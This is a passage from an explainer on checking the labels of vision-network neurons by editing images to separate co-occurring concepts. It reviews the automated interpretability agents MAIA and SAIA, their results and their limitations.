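The same test would expose the wrong label on the invented water neuron. If the label is "boat", removing the boat lowers the activation by only 19%, from 8.0 to 6.5, which suggests that the neuron mainly responds to something else. But the test can mislead for the other kinds of neuron. If a neuron responds strongly only to a boat and water together, removing the boat lowers its activation from 8 to 1, and the incomplete label "boat" appears fully correct. If a neuron responds to either, removing the boat doesn't change its activation,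 and "boat" appears wrong even though a boat alone activates the neuron fully.

Zaigrajew and colleagues illustrate the test with individual images and don't report how many labels passed. They describe two neurons for which the editor left the labelled object in some of the pictures. For another neuron, the editor altered unrelated parts of the scene, and the activation rose in one of the six pictures. Some edited images also had a different resolution from the originals, which seemed to lower activations artificially. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore recommend checking the edits by eye and note that when a result looks wrong, either the label or the editing could be at fault.

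### What else an edit changes

When an editor removes a boat from a lake, it has to fill the gap, usually with more water. A water neuron whose activation is averaged over the whole picture could become more active as a result. The boat would seem to suppress the neuron, though it was only covering part of the water. The editor may also leave the boat's reflection or wake in the picture, or remove the jetty too.

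Removing water is harder, because something else has to take its place. If the editor always replaces the lake with grass, the comparison is between water and grass, and a neuron that grass suppresses would look like a water neuron. Using several replacements, such as sand, gravel and a car park, makes this mistake less likely.

Edited pictures can also look unnatural to the network, and this matters most when only some of the four versions have been through the editor. In the invented example, suppose that the pictures of boats on water are original photographs, the other three versions are edits, and any edit lowers the activation by 1.0. Without this artefact, the four means would be:

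| | Boat | No boat |
|---|---|---|
| **Water** | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| **No water** | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The effect of water is now 5.8, the effect of the boat is 0.5 and the interaction is 0. The artefact therefore produced half of the apparent effect of the boat and all of the interaction. "Water" is still the right label, but a researcher who trusted the first set of numbers would have concluded that the neuron responds more strongly to water when a boat is present.

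Choosing top-activating images as the originals causes a similar error even if the editing is perfect. These images have high activations partly because of incidental details, such as a particular texture or angle, so any edit that disturbs them tends to lower the activation.

The researcher can measure these effects with control edits, such as removing an unrelated object of about the same size (a rock on the shore, for example) or removing the boat and then putting it back. If removing the rock lowers the activation as much as removing the boat does, the drop is not evidence for the label "boat". The researcher can also start some scenes from photographs of empty lakes or of boats on land and add the missing boat or water, so that the editing artefacts don't always appear in the same version of the scene.

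### Letting an agent design the experiments

Four versions of every scene take a lot of work if a person has to choose each edit. They also require someone to suspect the right pair of concepts. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, automated both steps with MAIA. It consists of a vision-language model, GPT-4V, that writes short programs to run experiments on a neuron, receives the resulting images and activations, and revises its hypothesis. Its programs can use the following tools:

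- retrieve the 15 images from ImageNet's validation set that activate the neuron most
- generate images from a prompt with Stable Diffusion v1.5
- edit images with InstructPix2Pix, a model that follows written instructions
- ask a separate copy of GPT-4V, which hasn't seen the earlier experiments, to describe the images or summarise what they share
- record results for later use

In one experiment, MAIA tested a neuron on images of a pet wearing a bow tie and a child wearing one. In another, it added antelope horns to a horse. Both changed what an object appeared with, which can't be done with a fixed set of top-activating images.

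Rott Shaham and colleagues applied MAIA to 100 neurons in each of three networks (a ResNet-152, a vision transformer called DINO, and CLIP's image encoder). They compared its labels with MILAN's and, for a quarter of the neurons, with labels from human experts who had the same tools. For each label, a language model wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron strongly and seven unrelated ones that should not. They pooled the prompts from all three sources and had another language model choose the seven that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it least. They then generated the images with DALL-E 3. In all three networks, images chosen for MAIA's labels activated the neurons more than those for MILAN's, and often about as much as those for the experts' labels.

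Pooling the prompts can help this test detect confounded labels. If MAIA labels a neuron "boat" and an expert labels it "water", the pool contains prompts for lakes without boats. Those prompts might be classed as unrelated to "boat", and the neuron's strong response to them would then count against the label. But if all three sources choose "boat", the pool may contain no such prompts. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the test is informative only if the labelling methods suggest relevant prompts.

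They also built 85 synthetic neurons with known labels, each using a segmentation system's confidence that a chosen concept was present as its output. Some detect a single concept, some detect either of two, and some detect one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. People who saw the correct label preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to the human experts' in 53%. These figures combine all three kinds of neuron, so they don't show how well MAIA recognises neurons that need both concepts. The judges also only chose the better of two descriptions, so the preferred one could still be wrong.

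#### A test with linked breeds and backgrounds

The best evidence that MAIA's experiments help with co-occurrence comes from a ResNet-18 trained on Spawrious, the generated dataset that links dog breeds to locations in its training images and changes the pairings in its test images. Rott Shaham and colleagues selected the 50 neurons in the final layer that were most useful for predicting the breed. They then had MAIA experiment on each one and choose those that responded to a breed whatever the background, and it chose 22. They trained a new classifier on those 22 neurons, still using images with the original pairings of breed and location.

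| Neurons used by the classifier | Number | Accuracy on the test images |
|---|---|---|
| All, in the original network | 512 | 73.1% |
| The 50 most useful | 50 | 77.9% |
| Random choice from those 50 | 22 | 70.5% |
| The 22 most useful | 22 | 75.7% |
| Chosen using MILAN | 23 | 78.6% |
| Chosen using GPT-4V and top-activating images only | 23 | 69.0% |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | 83.7% |

The top-activating images available to MAIA came from a set with the same pairings as the training images, so they couldn't reliably show whether a neuron responded to a breed or to its usual background. GPT-4V did worse on average than a random choice when it had only such images. MAIA, which uses the same model, did much better when it could also generate and edit images. This suggests that the improvement came from the experiments rather than the model's ability to interpret pictures. MAIA also slightly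 outperformed a classifier that used images with balanced pairings to choose its neurons (83.0%), although a classifier of 22 neurons fitted directly to balanced images reached 86.5%.

The result comes from one network and a single selection by MAIA, and it applies to the selected neurons as a group, so MAIA could still have misjudged some individual neurons. But the accuracy was measured on images with new pairings of dog and background, so a label couldn't succeed merely by fitting the usual pairings.

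#### Where MAIA fails

InstructPix2Pix sometimes failed to remove an object, removed the wrong one, or changed too much or too little of the picture. Stable Diffusion had trouble with prompts such as a flagpole without a flag. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore told MAIA to describe what should appear instead, for example by replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt, but some edits still failed. MAIA's labels improved when DALL-E 3 replaced Stable Diffusion, which suggests that image quality was limiting the results. LINE's removal test used a newer editor and directly instructed it to remove the object, but similar failures still occurred.

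Other errors come from MAIA's reasoning. It sometimes drew conclusions from very few images or favoured its existing hypothesis, so Rott Shaham and colleagues say it needs human supervision. They also warn that MAIA finding no evidence of a problem doesn't show that there is none. An agent testing whether a neuron responds to boats may try fishing boats, sailing boats and ferries, all on water, and treat each result as further support. The separate copy of GPT-4V can describe these pictures without being given the hypothesis, but it can't describe a boat on a trailer if MAIA never includes one in its tests.

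### Testing with and without the attribute

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a later agent that must test its own conclusion before it can finish. SAIA looks for attributes that affect a model's output for a given object, such as flowers that raise the score for "vase". It doesn't label hidden neurons, but its procedure could be applied to them because it needs only one number for each image.

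SAIA first generates and edits images in much the same way as MAIA until it reaches a conclusion. A separate language model then writes ten prompts for images of the object with the suspected attribute and ten for images without it. If the vision model's scores for the two sets are too similar, SAIA reviews the images and begins another round. In one case, SAIA concluded that a model gave teddy bears higher scores in educational settings. The highest scores in the test came from pictures of a child playing with the bear, which gave SAIA a better hypothesis to investigate. Most runs end after two to four rounds, and the limit is ten.

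Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial models with known dependencies. Each model combines an object detector with a second detector for an attribute, such as a beach behind a bird, and lowers its score if the attribute is missing. SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' scores on new images better than conclusions from a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model. They also did better than the best of ten such agents, so the advantage didn't come just from making more attempts. The predictions generally improved with each round.

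#### Models that depend on two attributes

Ten additional models depended on two attributes. Five needed both, as in a bench detector that prefers wooden benches on beaches, and five accepted either. The table shows how many models had neither, one or both of their attributes identified:

| Model | Agent | Neither found | One found | Both found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | MAIA-style | 1 | 4 | 0 |
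| Needs both | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Accepts either | MAIA-style | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Accepts either | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Li and colleagues credit SAIA's self-test, which includes pictures with only one of the attributes, for its success on the models that need both. These pictures correspond to the boat-only and water-only versions in the four-version design. The researchers suggest that on the models that accept either attribute, SAIA may stop once it has found one. This can explain only one of its four failures, because in the other three it found neither.

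The four-version design suggests another reason. Suppose a wooden bench on a beach gets a high score, and either the wood or the beach is enough to keep it high. An agent that changes only the wood to metal, or only the beach to a park, would see no effect and could reject both attributes. It would have to make both changes in the same picture to see the score fall.

For the bench detector that accepts either, SAIA concluded that the model preferred traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Li and colleagues think this happened because such benches are often wooden. If so, SAIA in effect gave the model a confounded label even though it could run experiments. There were only five models of each kind, so the exact success rates are uncertain, but this example shows that an agent that can edit images may still fail to separate the right concepts.

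#### Can the self-test be wrong too?

SAIA's self-test has the same weakness as CoSy, because its two sets of images differ in both the suspected attribute and whatever usually appears with it. For example, if a model's score for "dog" depends on water, SAIA could wrongly accept "beach" as the attribute unless it tested a dog on a beach with no water in view or a dog beside a lake.

The image generator can add to this problem. Li and colleagues studied a tie detector that gives higher scores when a man is wearing the tie. They varied how often the prompt "a person" produced a man. SAIA found the dependence every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator produced men more often. The unmodified generator drew a man almost every time for "a person wearing a tie". SAIA also did worse on artificial models with unusual dependencies, such as a tie detector that gives higher scores when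 a woman is wearing the tie. Li and colleagues think this may reflect biases in SAIA's language model.

SAIA detected obvious failures more reliably. When the researchers replaced half of its prompts with blank ones, which produced unrelated pictures, it detected the problem in 80% of these trials. Unrelated pictures are easier to recognise as failures than pictures of boats that always include water, which look like correct responses to the prompt.

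Li and colleagues also used photographs to check some of SAIA's conclusions, including that YOLOv8, an object detector for driving scenes, relies on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. On generated images, the average score for "pedestrian" was 0.54 with a crosswalk and 0.33 without one. On photographs, it was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without. Since the score dropped on both, the result is less likely to be an artefact of the image generator. But the photographs with and without crosswalks showed different scenes, and pedestrians away from crosswalks might be smaller or partly hidden. Painting out only the crosswalk in each photograph would keep the pedestrian the same.

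### Cost and later uses

MAIA depended on a commercial model, and Rott Shaham and colleagues found that free alternatives performed much worse. Zaigrajew and colleagues list OpenMAIA, a 2025 successor that uses open-source models. They object that such agents are complex and hard to interpret, and offer LINE as a simpler alternative. LINE's fixed procedure is easier to follow, but it can't adapt by editing a picture when two concepts appear together.

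Running an agent on every neuron is also expensive. Li and colleagues estimate that a full ten-round experiment costs about $3, and that each round takes 10–20 minutes. Examining 40 neurons would cost about $120, but 10,000 would cost about $30,000 and take about two to four years on one graphics card. These are upper limits, because most experiments finish sooner.

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) selects a small set of features from a sparse autoencoder that is enough to closely reproduce another classifier's predictions. It proposes naming only these few dozen features with an agent like MAIA, which can use generated or edited images to find a concept's boundaries. It still recommends that a person check the names. It also points out that even when a feature is named correctly, the classifier may be using it because of a spurious correlation.

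### What an auditor can conclude

As in the earlier example of snow and wolves, a confounded label can raise a false alarm or hide a real shortcut. Suppose an auditor of a pedestrian detector finds a neuron labelled "crosswalk" with a large positive weight into the output "pedestrian". To check the label, the auditor would make four versions of each street scene, with both the pedestrian and the crosswalk, only the pedestrian, only the crosswalk, and neither, and measure the neuron's activation on each. But a correct label only describes what activates the neuron. The output might barely depend on the neuron, because its weight is small or because other neurons cancel its effect.

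To test whether the detector relies on crosswalks through this neuron, the auditor can record its output on the same edited scenes, once normally and once with the neuron's activation set to 0. Suppose that painting out the crosswalk lowers the "pedestrian" score by 0.20 normally and by 0.05 with the neuron switched off (invented figures). Then the detector relies on crosswalks, and about three-quarters of the effect depends on this neuron. If the score falls by 0.20 both times, the detector still relies on crosswalks but doesn't need this neuron to do so. If the score doesn't fall in either case, these scenes show no sign of a shortcut, even if the label "crosswalk" is correct.

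Switching the neuron off by setting it to zero could disrupt the network in other ways, because zero may be an unusual activation for that neuron. A less disruptive test sets the neuron to the activation it had on the version of the image without a crosswalk and leaves everything else unchanged.

In their 2022 paper on MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues switched off neurons in this way. They trained a ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. In the test images, they wrote a random class name, which was usually wrong. The network classified 58.8% of these images correctly, compared with 69.9% of images without misleading text, so it had learned to rely partly on the writing.

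MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined in the network. Hernandez and colleagues switched off each of these 300 neurons to measure how much accuracy fell on ordinary validation images, then removed them one at a time, starting with the least important. Removing 13 raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points. When they applied the same procedure to all the neurons, the gain was less than 1 point.

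The comparison is good evidence that the descriptions helped locate neurons involved in the shortcut. It doesn't show that all 300 descriptions were correct, or even that each of the 13 removed neurons responded to text. Removing those neurons recovered less than half of the 11.1 points lost to the misleading text, so the network probably still relied on text through other neurons. The four-version test would be unusually easy to run on this dataset, because the researchers added the text themselves and could remove it without changing the rest of the picture.
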